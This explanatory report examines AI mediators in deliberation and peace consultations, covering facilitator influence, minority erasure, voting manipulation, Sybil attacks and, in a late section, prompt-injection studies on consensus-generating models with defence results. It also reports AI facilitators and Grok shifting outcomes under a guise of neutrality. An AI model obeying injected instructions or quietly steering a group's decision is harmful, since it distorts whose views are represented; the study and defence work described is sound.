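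When a post supported abortion rights, 35% of Grok's claims agreed with it and 10% disagreed. When a post opposed abortion, most of the claims agreed with it and 4% disagreed. After allowing for repeated runs, the researchers estimated that Grok was 24 percentage points more likely to back an anti-abortion post than an abortion-rights one (95% interval: 9 to 38 points).

The instructions contained four guidelines. The researchers removed one at a time and reran everything each time. The lean depended on the guideline that began "Provide truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives" ("based" is internet slang for unafraid to voice unpopular opinions). Without it, Grok no longer showed a statistically significant lean in either direction.

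That guideline does not mention abortion. Whoever wrote it may have wanted a lively, sceptical tone on every subject, and the audit can't show whether they foresaw this result. The audit also covered only one topic and used posts from 2016. Still, a mediator's instructions will contain equally general phrases, such as "be constructive" or "focus on practical steps". In talks about a disputed border, "focus on practical steps" could easily favour the side that wants to discuss trade first and sovereignty later.

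### Which proposals a facilitator repeats

The best evidence that such influence affects a real decision comes from *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, in which a Google DeepMind team had 879 people, in groups of three, divide $7,200 in donations among nine charities. Each group had three rounds, with three charities in each. Members wrote a split privately, discussed it by text for five minutes, then wrote a final split. The more closely a group agreed, the more its split counted towards the actual donations.

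The first study, with 204 people, compared three models as facilitators, each given a short instruction to help the group agree on an exact split. The second, with 675 people, used one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. It compared discussions with no facilitator, with one that summarised, and with one that looked for problems, such as a silent member or a hasty agreement, and responded mainly with questions. The team told both facilitators to be neutral and not to introduce their own ideas.

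Facilitation did not significantly increase agreement. On a 100-point scale, agreement rose by 28.9 points without a facilitator, 31.8 with the summariser and 26.4 with the questioner. At least half of the unfacilitated discussions ended in complete agreement, which left little room for improvement.

The facilitators did change what the groups agreed on. The Global Fund for Women's share was 5.5 percentage points smaller with the questioner than without a facilitator, and 3.8 points smaller with the summariser. The larger drop is about a sixth of the 33% each charity would get in an even three-way split. Someone who looked only at the agreement scores would have missed this effect.

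#### Why repetition might matter

The team attributes the shifts to facilitators restating the splits people propose, including unusual ones. People's estimates tend to move towards a number they have just seen, an effect psychologists call anchoring. If one member suggests 70% for a charity and the facilitator repeats it in a summary, an outlier becomes the figure everyone else argues from. The shifts were larger for charities on which people's splits varied more, where there would be more outliers to repeat.

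Transcripts from the first study show how this can happen. In one discussion, a member suggested 40% for each of two animal charities and 20% for housing orphans. Another member, who had split everything between the animal charities, said they could "definitely change". The facilitator wrote this member's split as 50/50/0 and repeated it in four more messages within 90 seconds, and the orphans got nothing. But the facilitator also asked whether anyone wanted to make a case for the orphans, and all three members had said they preferred animals, so the group might have reached the same result anyway. In another discussion, the facilitator opened with three splits of its own, and two of the three members then answered "option b" and "option c".

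Facilitators in that study also wrote a great deal. GPT-5 mini averaged 579 words per discussion, while the three people together wrote about 100.

But repetition does not fully explain the main result, because the larger drop came with the questioner, which was supposed to ask for reasons rather than recap. It stepped in most often when a group agreed without giving reasons. Perhaps being asked for them led groups to move money away from causes that are harder to defend in five minutes. The experiment was not designed to separate these explanations.

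#### Feeling included

Participants preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive, but messages were spread about as unequally among members with one as without. People also wrote slightly fewer messages with a facilitator, 14 per discussion instead of 15. When asked whether they had felt heard, participants gave an average of 4.4 out of 5 with either facilitator and 4.5 without one. The researchers call this an "illusion of inclusion". A facilitator that thanks a quiet member by name makes the discussion feel fairer, whether or not that member has any more influence on the result. Organisers who rely on satisfaction surveys would therefore miss both this illusion and the shift in the money.

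#### How far to trust the result

The team had not planned the analysis of individual charities and describes it as exploratory. Two facilitators and nine charities make 18 comparisons, so about one would look significant at the usual 5% level by chance. The evidence for the drops for the women's fund was much stronger (p < 0.001), and they would remain significant after a simple correction for 18 tests. However, the team compared the final splits, not how much each group had changed, so some of the gap could reflect groups that liked the charity less to begin with. Members of a group also influence each other, so a test that treats them as independent makes a result look more certain than it is.

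The experiment had no human facilitators, who also repeat proposals and may steer a group just as much. Five minutes is very short, and the participants had little reason to oppose one another. A negotiator with firm instructions would probably resist an anchor better than a volunteer choosing between good causes. But she may have to settle a number that nobody has strong grounds for, such as the width of a buffer zone, and an anchor can have the most influence in such cases.

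### The Habermas Machine's bias test

In the Habermas Machine's virtual citizens' assembly, opinion across the groups moved in the same direction on several questions. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* reports that the system's own team tested whether slanted statements had caused this and found no evidence that they had.

The researchers used software that turns a text into a list of 768 numbers, with similar lists for texts that have similar meanings. For each question, they drew a line from a sentence that rejected the position to one that supported it, and placed every opinion and group statement along that line. A group's "agree bias" was the share of its statements that were closer to the supporting end than the group's median opinion. If slanted statements were changing people's minds, groups with a higher agree bias should have had more members who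 came to support the position.

That relationship was not statistically significant (slope 0.11, standard error 0.07, p = 0.152). A similar test found no sign that statements favouring a group's majority had drawn people towards it (slope 0.058, p = 0.37). Other results also count against a crude slant. On the same line, 96% of group statements lay between the most opposed opinions in their group. The shifts in the assembly were not all to one political side. Support rose for easier asylum but also for national pride, and opposition to free universal childcare rose from 33% to 41%, although the childcare change could easily be due to chance.

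According to the article's summary, the shifts "were not attributable to biases in the AI". The test doesn't support so firm a conclusion, because it could have caught a very strong effect but could easily have missed one large enough to matter. With that standard error, the true slope could be anywhere from about −0.03 to 0.25. If the slope compares plain proportions, as the description suggests, a value of 0.25 would mean that a group shown only agree-leaning statements had 25 percentage points more converts than a group shown none. By comparison, the largest shift with strong evidence in the assembly, on prisons, was 15 points.

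It also compared groups with each other, so if the machine had tilted every group's statement on prisons by the same amount, the comparison would have shown no slope. This is a serious gap, because we would expect a uniform tilt from a model that carries the same training into every discussion.

The measure is coarse. Positions on the line matched people's own ratings of their opinions reasonably well (a correlation of 0.64), but noise in the measure tends to make a slope look flatter than it is. The line also records only how far a text supports or opposes the proposal in question. A statement could match the group's median position and still steer the group through the reasons it puts first or a new proposal it adds. The charity experiment found a shift in what groups chose, which is a more direct measure. A stronger test would randomly assign some groups to receive deliberately slanted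 statements and measure how far those groups moved.

### When people take the machine for a neutral judge

The political philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg responded to the Habermas Machine study in a May 2025 letter in *Science*. According to MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)*, they worried that participants may have trusted the system because they thought it was objective, without understanding the design choices behind it. Those choices include how statements are ranked and how the model is tuned. mattdpearce's *What if everybody argued at the same time?* quotes them as writing that "changes to the model parameters would shift which statements are selected as most representative".

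Even a model that has no political leanings and writes without slant must use some rule to count opinions, and another reasonable rule could produce a different winner from the same opinions. No rule is neutral in the way people may imagine. If they treat the winner as a finding about what the group thinks, rather than the product of one rule among several, they may defer to it more than they should.

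This objection does not apply to some of the Habermas Machine's results. Participants preferred statements that took account of their critiques to statements that did not, and a belief in the machine's objectivity cannot explain that preference because a machine wrote both. That belief could still help explain why people endorsed the statements so readily and why their opinions moved afterwards. Researchers could test this by showing every group the same statement and telling half of the groups that another participant wrote it.

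Delegates would probably be less trusting than the British volunteers, since it's their job to ask who built a system and what it rewards, but the people they have to persuade at home may not ask. A minister who tells parliament that an impartial machine found the fairest compromise might well believe it, but would be crediting the machine with an authority it doesn't have.

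## How minority and dissenting views can be lost

A text that leans towards neither side can still leave out the views of people who disagree with most of their own group. Suppose a mediator consults a thousand people in a border region about reopening a crossing that has been closed since a war. Most want it open for trade. Some have relatives who disappeared near the crossing, and they want a joint search for the missing before it reopens.

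The draft may leave out the families' demand for a search. It may reduce the demand to a vague phrase such as "participants also raised humanitarian concerns", from which no official would learn that anyone wanted a search. Or the families may drop the demand themselves, because they read a draft that seems to represent everyone's views and conclude that no one else shares their demand.

Each of these losses needs a different check. Comparing the text with the original submissions will reveal an omission. To catch blurring, somebody has to ask the families whether they recognise their demand in the text. Giving up is the hardest to detect, because people who have given up will say in a survey that they agree with the text, yet may still block the road on the day the crossing opens.

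### Minorities in the Habermas Machine trials

In the main trials of the Habermas Machine, 803 of the 1,047 rounds began with some disagreement. DeepMind's paper *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* estimates how much the minority in each group influenced the statement. It uses the same line from rejection to support as in its bias test, and treats the statement's position on that line as a weighted average of the members' positions. Minorities made up 29% of a group on average. Their weight was 0.29 in the first statements, equal to their share, and 0.36 in the statements revised after critiques.

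If the majority's opinions average 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the minority's average 0.2, a minority weight of 0.29 puts the statement at 0.63, and a weight of 0.36 moves it to 0.58. According to the team, the first statement appeals to the majority, the minority criticises it, and the revision moves towards the critics.

People's opinions tended to move the other way, toward the majority. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, depending on the cohort, and the minority in 20% to 26%. A majority has more members who could switch, so if everyone had been equally likely to change sides, minorities would have grown more often than majorities. Members of the minority were therefore probably much more likely to switch, although some of the majority's growth may have come from people who started out neutral.

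Both results can be true because the weights describe the text, while the growth figures track people's views. A statement can give two dissenters in a group of five more than their share of the wording, and one of them can still read it and decide that the others have a point. Seeing an objection treated seriously in the text may even make it easier for the objector to change their mind.

If people changed their position because good arguments convinced them, the deliberation worked, but if they gave in because the text looked like everybody's view, the group lost an objection that nobody had answered. According to Tessler and colleagues, participants almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view. But people may not notice such pressure, just as participants in the charity experiment felt included even though participation had not become more equal.

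The format may add to the pressure on dissenters, because members never saw one another's opinions. In a group that split 3 to 2, neither dissenter could be sure that anyone else agreed with them. An experiment could test this by telling half the groups how they had split. If fewer dissenters changed sides in those groups, the appearance of consensus must have been part of the reason dissenters in the other groups did.

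The weights also don't fully show how the statements treated minority views. An average of 0.29 could combine groups whose statement ignored the minority with groups whose statement followed it closely. A statement can also fall at the right point between yes and no without mentioning why the minority disagreed. When outside raters compared the machine's statements with those of the human mediators, they thought the machine captured the majority's view better, but they saw no difference in whether the statements included the minority's view.

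### What plain summaries leave out

Instead of using the Habermas Machine, many consultations could simply give a language model all the answers and ask for a summary. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well this works. The researchers put each of ten questions, on subjects such as tariffs, refugees and tipping, to a different group of 300 people in the United States, collecting 3,000 written opinions. Five models wrote 750 summaries of them. Another 4,500 people then each wrote their own opinion and rated a summary from 1 to 5 on several qualities, including how well it reflected their perspective. The researchers call the dataset DeliberationBank.

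The researchers wanted to compare 18 models, which meant scoring far more summaries than people could read. Existing language models were poor judges because the correlation between their scores and people's never exceeded 0.4 (1 would be perfect agreement). So they trained a small model on the human ratings. Its scores had a correlation of about 0.48 with people's, which is better but still moderate.

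The team identified minorities in two ways. In one, they collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two of the questions, about tariffs and about how AI had changed people's lives, and asked the writers whether they thought their view differed from most Americans'. Every model's summaries represented those who said yes less well than the others. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI.

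The team also used software to pick out opinions with an unusual meaning. Across all ten questions, these scored about 0.036 lower than the rest, while opinions picked at random scored about 0.001 lower. On the 1-to-5 scale that people used, 0.036 is about 0.3 points. That is a small loss for any one person, but it was nearly the same for every model (0.031 to 0.040), so an organiser could not have avoided it by choosing a different model. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

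These minorities differ somewhat from the kind a mediator worries about. The two methods picked out mostly different people, with less than 10% overlap. The software flagged one person for using AI to help brew kombucha, which is not a dissenting view that needs protection. Many of those who felt they were in a minority had written fairly ordinary opinions, often in hesitant language. The trained judge may give odd or hesitant opinions low scores whatever the summary contains, which would explain part of the gap. A better test would use a minority with a definite shared demand, like the families at the crossing, and ask its members to read the summary.

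The order of the opinions made no consistent difference when the researchers tested two models on lists of 500 and 1,000 opinions. People whose opinions came near the end fared about as well as those whose opinions came near the start. The quality of the summaries improved as the number of opinions rose from 10 to about 100, then levelled off.

### Why votes and critiques may help

The Habermas Machine seems to have served minorities better than these summaries did, but the comparison is unfair because the researchers measured different things and five people are much easier to represent than a thousand. One dissenter in a group of five supplies a fifth of the input, while ten dissenters among a thousand supply only a hundredth, and a one-page summary has to leave out most of its input.

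The predicted votes probably help, because a plain summary is written without checking what each member would think of it. But a majority ranking still lets three members outvote two. The critiques seem more important, because the minority's weight rose above its share only after members had criticised the first statement. Anyone that statement had ignored could say so while the text could still change.

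Critiques are harder to use in a large group. With a thousand participants, a model would have to condense the critiques, which could lose the same views again. The proposal to seat 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables of ten could also lose minority views. Suppose 50 residents share a view and the organisers seat everyone at random. About 60 tables will have no supporters of the view, and nearly all the others will have one or two. If each table's statement drops points that only one or two members made, the view will disappear at the first stage, although its supporters could have filled five tables.

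### Whether agreement is the right goal

Some political theorists appeal to Habermas himself to argue that the system should not be looking for agreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarises his theory as holding that a rule is valid if everyone it affects could agree to it in a rational discussion. On that view, agreement matters because of the reasons behind it. The Habermas Machine instead searches for wording that people will endorse, whether or not anyone has convinced anyone else.

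Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but warns that a "generator of consensus" raises problems about the nature of the agreement and who is morally included in it. Palomo Hernández objects that the machine gives humans a secondary role and turns agreement from an ideal that guides discussion into a required result. Sætra adds in BLOG@CACM that theorists of deliberation have moved away from rational consensus towards pluralism and conflict. He fears that AI mediation may result in a "consensus machine".

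Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025) argue more broadly in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation* that treating AI as the solution takes the politics out of political problems. They also worry that this approach bypasses the organisations between citizens and the state. This matters for dissent because a minority usually needs an organisation to keep pressing its demand after a consultation ends.

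Tessler and colleagues at DeepMind reply that a group statement can also record a disagreement. They suggest the form "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y", which could set the agenda for the next discussion. Diplomats do something similar when they put disputed wording in square brackets and carry on with the rest of the text.

This is a good answer to the charge that an AI mediator must erase conflict, but a weaker defence of the machine DeepMind built. Its training and simulated election both favour statements that people like, without specifically rewarding an accurate record of who disagrees about what. In the border consultation, the traders might well prefer a statement that does not mention the missing.

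*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* proposes making such a record compulsory. Every draft would have to include at least one minority criticism and a line naming the conflicts that remain unresolved. The system would also mark a draft down for erasure, which it would calculate as

erasure = sum of [importance × (1 − best match)], taken over all the important criticisms.

The best match is the similarity, from 0 to 1, between a criticism and the closest clause in the draft. If the families' demand has an importance of 1 and a best match of 0.3, it adds 0.7 to the penalty. If the draft repeats the demand almost word for word, the penalty barely increases.

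The proposal is an untested blueprint. The formula would probably be better at catching omitted views than blurred ones, because texts on the same subject tend to count as similar. "Participants expressed concern about missing persons" might score well even though it leaves out the families' condition that the search come first. Someone would also have to decide which criticisms are important, and a majority might disagree with the families.

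### Several statements instead of one

A more radical remedy is to produce a slate, a short list of statements that may contradict one another, instead of a single statement. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) designed a process for doing this in *Generative Social Choice*. Each statement represents an equal share of the participants, so with 100 people and five statements, each one represents 20 people.

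In this process, a language model predicts how highly a given person would rate a given statement, and writes new statements for groups of people with similar views. With 100 participants, the process first looks for the statement that a group of 20 people would all rate as highly as possible. It adds that statement to the slate, sets aside the 20 people who like it most, and repeats the search among the remaining 80. Members of a large majority drop out of the search once they have a statement, so the majority cannot take every place on the slate.

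#### What the guarantee promises

Fish and colleagues call their guarantee balanced justified representation. For n people and k statements, it requires a way of matching each person to one statement, with about n/k people per statement, that leaves no group for which all of the following are true:

- the group has at least n/k members
- some statement exists, on the slate or not, that every member would rate at a certain level or higher
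- every member rates the statement they were matched to below that level.

Suppose 100 people from the border region divide into three camps, and for each camp there is a statement that all its members would give the top rating.

| View | People | What the process gives them |
|---|---|---|
| Open the crossing now | 60 | Three statements, perhaps with different conditions |
| Search for the missing first | 25 | One statement, matched to 20 of them |
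| Keep the crossing closed for good | 15 | A share of the fifth statement |

If the 100 people had voted on each place in turn, the 60 could have won all five. With the slate, the demand for a search is certain to get a place, because otherwise 25 people could all name the same statement as better.

The fifth statement has to serve the 15 opponents and the five remaining people who want a search first. The process chooses the statement that gets the highest rating from whichever of these 20 people likes it least, which might be "The crossing should not open yet". All 20 could accept that, but it blurs the opponents' view that the crossing should never open. The guarantee does not help the opponents because it applies only to groups of at least 20. A slate of ten statements would help them by lowering the threshold to ten people, but it would give readers twice as much to take in.

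The guarantee is also a little weaker than a promise that any 20 people with a shared view will get their own statement. A group has a claim only if every member is badly served. If 20 people share a view and one of them is matched to a different statement that suits that person just as well as one expressing the shared view, the other 19 have no claim.

#### How well it worked

The mathematical proof assumes that the model predicts ratings perfectly and always finds the best statement. In tests, GPT-4o's predictions put two differing ratings in the right order 87% of the time. As a safeguard for important decisions, Fish and colleagues suggest having participants vote on both the slate and each other's statements. The organisers would adopt the slate only if the votes revealed no group with a valid complaint.

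In August 2024 the researchers asked 100 US residents about abortion policy and produced a slate of five statements. Three were clearly in favour of abortion rights and one was clearly against. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but also the view that it should be legal in cases of special hardship. A new sample of 100 people then rated the statements, and the researchers matched 20 people to each statement so that the average rating was as high as possible. Of the 100 people, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one rated it below "well".

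The researchers also tried a much simpler method, giving GPT-4o all the answers and asking for five statements in a single request, and it did almost as well. With those five statements, 78 people gave one of the top two ratings and three rated their statement below "well". Much of the benefit may therefore come from allowing five statements rather than one.

The researchers checked each slate for valid complaints by testing it against the statements on the other. The largest group that would have done better with a statement from the other slate had five members under the new method and nine under the simple one, both well short of the 20 needed for a valid complaint. The five people in the first group were too small a minority for the guarantee to protect, and they all gave the top rating to a statement that called for criminalising abortion in every case and a lower rating to the statement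 they were matched to.

*Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025), a sequel with the same main title, replaced the fixed number of statements with a limit on the total number of words. With 80 people and 160 words, each person in effect controls two words, so a group of 20 can claim a 40-word statement. This also prevents a slate from making a minority look larger than it is. If nine people hold one view and one person holds the opposite, two statements of equal length would mislead a reader about the balance of opinion. The new rule gives the nine people nine-tenths of the words.

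Their experiments compare a method based on predicted ratings with a single request to GPT-4o on the same opinions, a comparison that the Habermas Machine and DeliberationBank results do not allow. The opinions came from three sets of drug reviews and a Polis consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky. To look for valid complaints, they tested a sample of alternative statements against each slate. Between 5% and 19% of the alternatives revealed a complaint about the new method's slates, compared with 13% to 65% for slates from the single request. The new method did better on all four sets. However, no participants rated these slates. GPT-4o estimated the ratings, using different and more elaborate instructions than it had used to build the slates.

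### When states need a single text

A slate suits a consultation held alongside peace talks, because it shows a mediator which positions exist and roughly how many people hold each. For the young Yemenis, it could have set out both sides of the three questions that divided them almost evenly. But a ceasefire needs a single text, because a commander given five contradictory statements would not know where to withdraw to. Someone still has to choose between the statements or combine them, and a minority that won a place on the slate can lose it at that stage, because the guarantee no longer applies.

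Proportional representation also depends on whom the organisers count. If 60 participants come from one side of a conflict and 20 from the other, a slate of four statements could give the larger side three. The smaller side would reasonably feel that it had lost a vote before the talks began. A separate slate for each side would avoid this problem and show each delegation the minority views among its own people as well as its opponent's.

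The method is even cruder when the participants are governments. A slate of five statements for the UN's 193 members would guarantee representation only to blocs of at least 39 states. Under a consensus rule, any state in a smaller bloc could still block the final text, and a mediator who relied on the slate might not anticipate the objection.

A mediator could keep the slate next to the single text and note which article, if any, responds to each statement. The families at the crossing would then find their demand for a search either in the agreement or on a list of what the agreement leaves out. A minority report attached to the text would do much the same more simply. In either case, the governments would have to publish evidence that some of their own people oppose the deal. They may refuse, particularly if the deal still needs approval from a parliament or in a referendum.

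## How participants, operators and states could manipulate the process

An AI mediator can bias a text or drop a minority's demand even when everyone involved is honest. In talks over territory or money, someone will also have a reason to cause such distortions deliberately, and what they can do depends on their access to the system. Participants can only write and vote. The operator runs the process and chooses the question, the model's instructions and the counting rule. The company that supplies the model, and any government with power over that company, may be able to read what the parties write or alter the model. Manipulation is usually harder for the other parties to notice when the manipulator has more access.

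### Participants who misstate their views

The Habermas Machine relies on people writing what they really think, as Tessler and colleagues acknowledge. An exaggerated opinion could distort the predicted scores and, under some counting rules, change the winner. Tessler and colleagues warn that participants might learn to exploit this by using the system repeatedly, even without understanding how it works. Other participants would be unlikely to notice, because a false opinion looks like a sincere one. Human mediators have the same problem, since negotiators often overstate what they cannot accept. But an experienced mediator can question a claim, ask other people about it and remember who has bluffed before.

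Participants may sometimes gain more by pretending to be moderate than by exaggerating their views. In *Recommender Systems for Democracy*, Berdoz, Brunner and colleagues (2025) studied Smartvote, a Swiss website that matches voters with election candidates by comparing their answers to 75 questions. Smartvote squares the gaps between answers, so one large gap counts for more than several small ones with the same total. Suppose a voter answers "yes" (100) to one question and "no" (0) to another. A candidate who says "yes" to both is at a distance of 100 from the voter, while one who says "rather yes" (75) to both is at a distance of only 79. In simulations with real election data, a party that softened all its answers could appear up to 248% more often among the top recommendations. Smartvote does not mediate, but an AI mediator that looks for text close to everyone's position could reward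 false moderation in the same way.

#### Why no reasonable ranking rule can prevent it

Ranking statements instead of scoring them rules out exaggeration, but people can still gain by giving a false order. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, proved in the 1970s, shows that this weakness is unavoidable. It applies to any voting rule that picks exactly one winner from three or more options, leaves nothing to chance and allows people to hold any order of preference. According to Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, at least one of these things must be true of such a rule:

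- one particular voter always gets their first choice, whatever the others want
- some option can never win
- in some situations, a voter can get a better result by misreporting their preferences.

Few groups would accept a voting rule under which one member always decides the outcome or some option can never win, so participants can sometimes game any rule a group is likely to use.

Participants can also manipulate the Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine uses. In the earlier example, nine people rank statements X, Y and Z. Four choose the order X, Y, Z; three choose Z, X, Y; and two choose Y, Z, X. The Schulze method picks X, which the last two people like least. If those two pretend to prefer Z to Y, Z beats both X and Y by 5 to 4 and wins, so they get their second choice instead of their last. One of them acting alone could turn X's win into a tie between X and Z.

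The theorem does not mean that lying usually helps. The two voters needed a good idea of how the other seven would vote, and a bad guess might have lost them a chance of getting Y. Participants in the Habermas Machine trials never saw one another's opinions or rankings, so lying would have been risky. Delegates who have negotiated with each other for years can guess much better.

Replacing ballots with written opinions does not remove the problem. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved that, apart from trivial cases, no procedure free of chance can guarantee every participant a single course of action that is best whatever the others do, even if it doesn't use ballots. The Habermas Machine drafts its statements partly at random, so this result does not strictly cover the whole system. Chance is a poor remedy anyway, because governments would be unlikely to settle a border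 by the kinds of lottery that always reward honesty. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, showed that these lotteries are mixtures of rules under which only one voter's ballot can matter and rules under which only two options can win. A group could, for example, draw one member's name and adopt that person's favourite statement, or draw two statements and hold a majority vote between them.

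The theorem does not apply to a choice between only two options, where nobody can gain by voting for the one they like less. The last step of the Habermas Machine, a choice between the first winning statement and the revised one, is therefore safe from this kind of manipulation when considered by itself.

Negotiations over a number can also be safe from manipulation if each party prefers values closer to its own ideal. Suppose five states want a monitoring mission to last 3, 6, 8, 12 and 24 months, and a mediator proposes the average, 10.6. If the last state asks for 60 months, the average rises to 17.8. The middle value is 8 months in both cases, so a mediator who always proposed it would give that state no reason to exaggerate. But two governments negotiating alone have no middle value, and any government that dislikes the proposed number can still refuse to sign.

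Conitzer and Walsh list the Schulze method among the voting rules for which a computer can efficiently find a successful lie, given the other votes. *Coalitional Manipulation for Schulze's Rule* (2013) shows that groups of voters can do the same. The method therefore lacks the protection some researchers had hoped for, that finding such a lie would take too much computing. Habermas Machine participants usually ranked four statements, which have only 24 possible orders, so a participant could try them all.

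Software agents that vote for their users might look for such lies without being asked. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026) describes a benchmark that compares a model's ballot with the best possible lie, calculated exactly. The benchmark also counts attempts to lie when lying cannot help.

Conitzer and Walsh point out that voters with less information tend to cast less effective votes when others vote strategically. In diplomacy, this would probably disadvantage small delegations that lack analysts to work out everyone else's preferences. Designers may be able to limit the damage. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes a way to train a model on several groups' preferences that caps, but does not eliminate, what a group can gain by misreporting its own.

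### Fake participants in open consultations

A dishonest participant who can join more than once has less need to vote strategically. Security researchers call the use of many false identities a Sybil attack. Closed talks between delegations are largely immune because everyone knows who is in the room, but an online consultation that anyone can join is much more exposed.

A few fake accounts can change the result of bridging-based ranking. In the earlier example of a vote on two statements, at least 75% of side A approved each statement, but only 8 of the 20 people on side B approved X, while 16 approved Y, so the max-min rule chose Y. If nine fake accounts join side B, approve X and reject Y, side B's apparent approval becomes 59% for X (17 of 29) and 55% for Y (16 of 29), and X wins. Because the rule protects the smaller side by giving its approval decisive weight, that side is also the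 best one to impersonate.

A platform such as Polis, which infers opinion groups from votes, is vulnerable to a different attack. Accounts that vote alike could look like a new group, and their rejections would then lower the ranking of statements that the real groups agree on. Either attack would benefit anyone who wants a mediator to misread public opinion, including a government that wants to show that its opponent's population supports its terms.

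In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million public comments about its rules for internet providers. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake, including more than 7 million that one college student had submitted using invented identities. No fraud of this kind appears to have been documented in a peace consultation, but some of the Libyan dialogues recruited people through an open call, and an impostor could have been hard to spot.

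*A Survey of Social Cybersecurity* (2025) recommends stricter registration, phone number checks and monitoring for suspicious patterns of activity. In a war, however, people may refuse to give a phone number if an armed group could use it to find them. Letting political parties nominate the participants, as CMI did in Yemen, keeps strangers out but gives party leaders influence over who is heard. Monitoring is becoming less reliable because a language model can give every fake account its own plausible opinion in the local dialect.

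Even systems designed to resist manipulation may not check whether anyone votes twice. *Rules Before Oracles* (2026) tests a deliberative polling system against coordinated groups of up to a quarter of the participants. Some groups try to borrow support by linking their arguments to the most popular ones, and others flood the discussion with near-duplicates. The tests assume that nobody votes twice, and the system's users must supply the identity checks.

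### Prompt injection

A participant can attempt to manipulate an AI mediator through prompt injection, which means putting instructions to the model in a submission, such as telling it to ignore the other parties. A human mediator would dismiss such a note, but a language model may obey it, because it receives both the operator's instructions and the participants' opinions as text and does not reliably keep them apart. Unlike attacks on a server, prompt injection requires no special access. The operator cannot simply lock participants out, because a deliberation system has to accept text from them.

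*Prompt Injection Vulnerability of Consensus Generating Applications in Digital Democracy* (Gudiño, Contet and colleagues, 2025; last revised February 2026) tested prompt injection on real opinions from a Habermas Machine experiment. The researchers took groups of three to six opinions on 62 policy questions and replaced one opinion in each group with an injected text, trying up to 80 variants. Three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4.1 Nano and Apertus 8B) then wrote one consensus statement from the original opinions and another from the altered ones. Software labelled each statement as for the policy, against it or ambiguous, and the researchers counted how often the two labels matched.

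Each group's balance was the average of its members' opinions, with supporters scored +1, opponents −1 and unclear opinions 0. One supporter, three opponents and one unclear opinion give −0.4. All three models were vulnerable, most of all when this average was near zero. Texts phrased as orders, or as claims that agreement was impossible, tended to work better than emotional appeals or invented statistics. The attacks also succeeded more often when the result suited right-wing unionist parties than when it suited left-wing parties that favour independence for parts of the United Kingdom.

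Some of the weakness in evenly divided groups comes from the experiment's design. If two people support a policy, two oppose it and a new supporter replaces the fifth member, even an accurate summary should change. The experiment also left out the parts of the Habermas Machine that might have caught an attack. A hijacked draft would normally have to win the simulated election and then a vote by the participants, who could see that it did not reflect their views.

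*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) reports a newer version of the study with seven models. When the injected text supported the policy, 79.2% of the ambiguous statements and 58% of the statements against the policy changed to favour it. The 58% figure is harder to attribute to the study's design, although some of the majorities against the policy were narrow. Every model was most vulnerable when the original statement was ambiguous.

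#### How well the defences work

The researchers built a three-layer defence. First, a language model checks for injected text and deletes any opinion it flags. This filter caught 99.31% of the injected texts and flagged none of the genuine opinions. The second layer converts each remaining opinion into a position (for, against or unclear) and a list of reasons, so the participant's own words never reach the writing model. For the third layer, the researchers retrained the writing model to list everyone's position and identify the majority before drafting. Gudiño-Rosero reports how often an attack still shifted the statement's position for one model, Llama 3.1 8B.

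| Defence | Statements that shifted |
|---|---|
| None | 57.9% |
| Filter | 47.7% |
| Filter and structured opinions | 41.6% |
| Filter, structured opinions and retraining | 20.2% |

A filter that caught nearly every attack lowered the total by only about ten points. Most of the remaining shifts cannot have come from the model obeying the injected text, because the filter had removed it. The small model was probably just bad at working out where the group stood once an opinion was missing, which would also explain why teaching it to count helped most. A builder could therefore gain a lot by having an ordinary program do the counting. Giving an agent a calculator, without retraining it, reduced the shifts to 29.6%.

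Even without an attack, the full defence changed the position of about 15% of statements. It also teaches the model to follow the majority, which could make it worse at recording a minority's objections. A mediator most needs to know when a group is evenly divided, but in the February version, Gudiño and colleagues found that the defended model still sometimes made an evenly divided group appear clearly for or against.

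The filter scored near-perfectly on a limited set of attacks that the researchers wrote themselves, all in ordinary language. They did not test texts that look like computer code. Gudiño-Rosero argues that anyone can study a published filter and write around it, so a high score on known attacks does not guarantee that the filter will stop new ones. All seven models tested were small. Leading models may resist better, but the researchers did not test any, so an operator would have to test the particular model in use.

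Changing the process may protect against injected text more than a better filter would. If a large consultation drafts a statement at each small table before combining the statements, an injected text can at first affect only one table's statement. Participants could also choose between summaries before the model writes a common text.

Prompt injection is already happening outside deliberation. Gudiño and colleagues cite reports that academics hid instructions in their papers to influence reviews written by AI. No comparable case from a mediation seems to be public. A delegation would take a large risk by trying it in talks between two governments, because the other side would know whose document contained the hidden text. The risk would be smaller in a consultation with thousands of anonymous submissions, where people might never read the one that contained it.

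### Operators who set the terms

An operator can manipulate the process without tricking the model, because the operator tells it what to do. The operator could be a mediator who wants a quick success, a government hosting the talks or a donor with a preferred solution. Participants usually see only the question and the drafts, so they can't tell which other questions or rules the operator considered.

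Berdoz and colleagues calculated that changing the formula Smartvote uses to match voters with candidates could make one party appear up to 105% more often in the top recommendations. Choosing favourable questions from the existing list could raise a party's appearances by up to 261%. In the canton of St. Gallen, the Green Party would have appeared 120% more often if Smartvote had used only the 12 questions that suited the party best. A designer can also double a question's weight by asking nearly the same question twice. These figures are worst cases from simulations, and the researchers do not suggest that Smartvote's operators did any of this.

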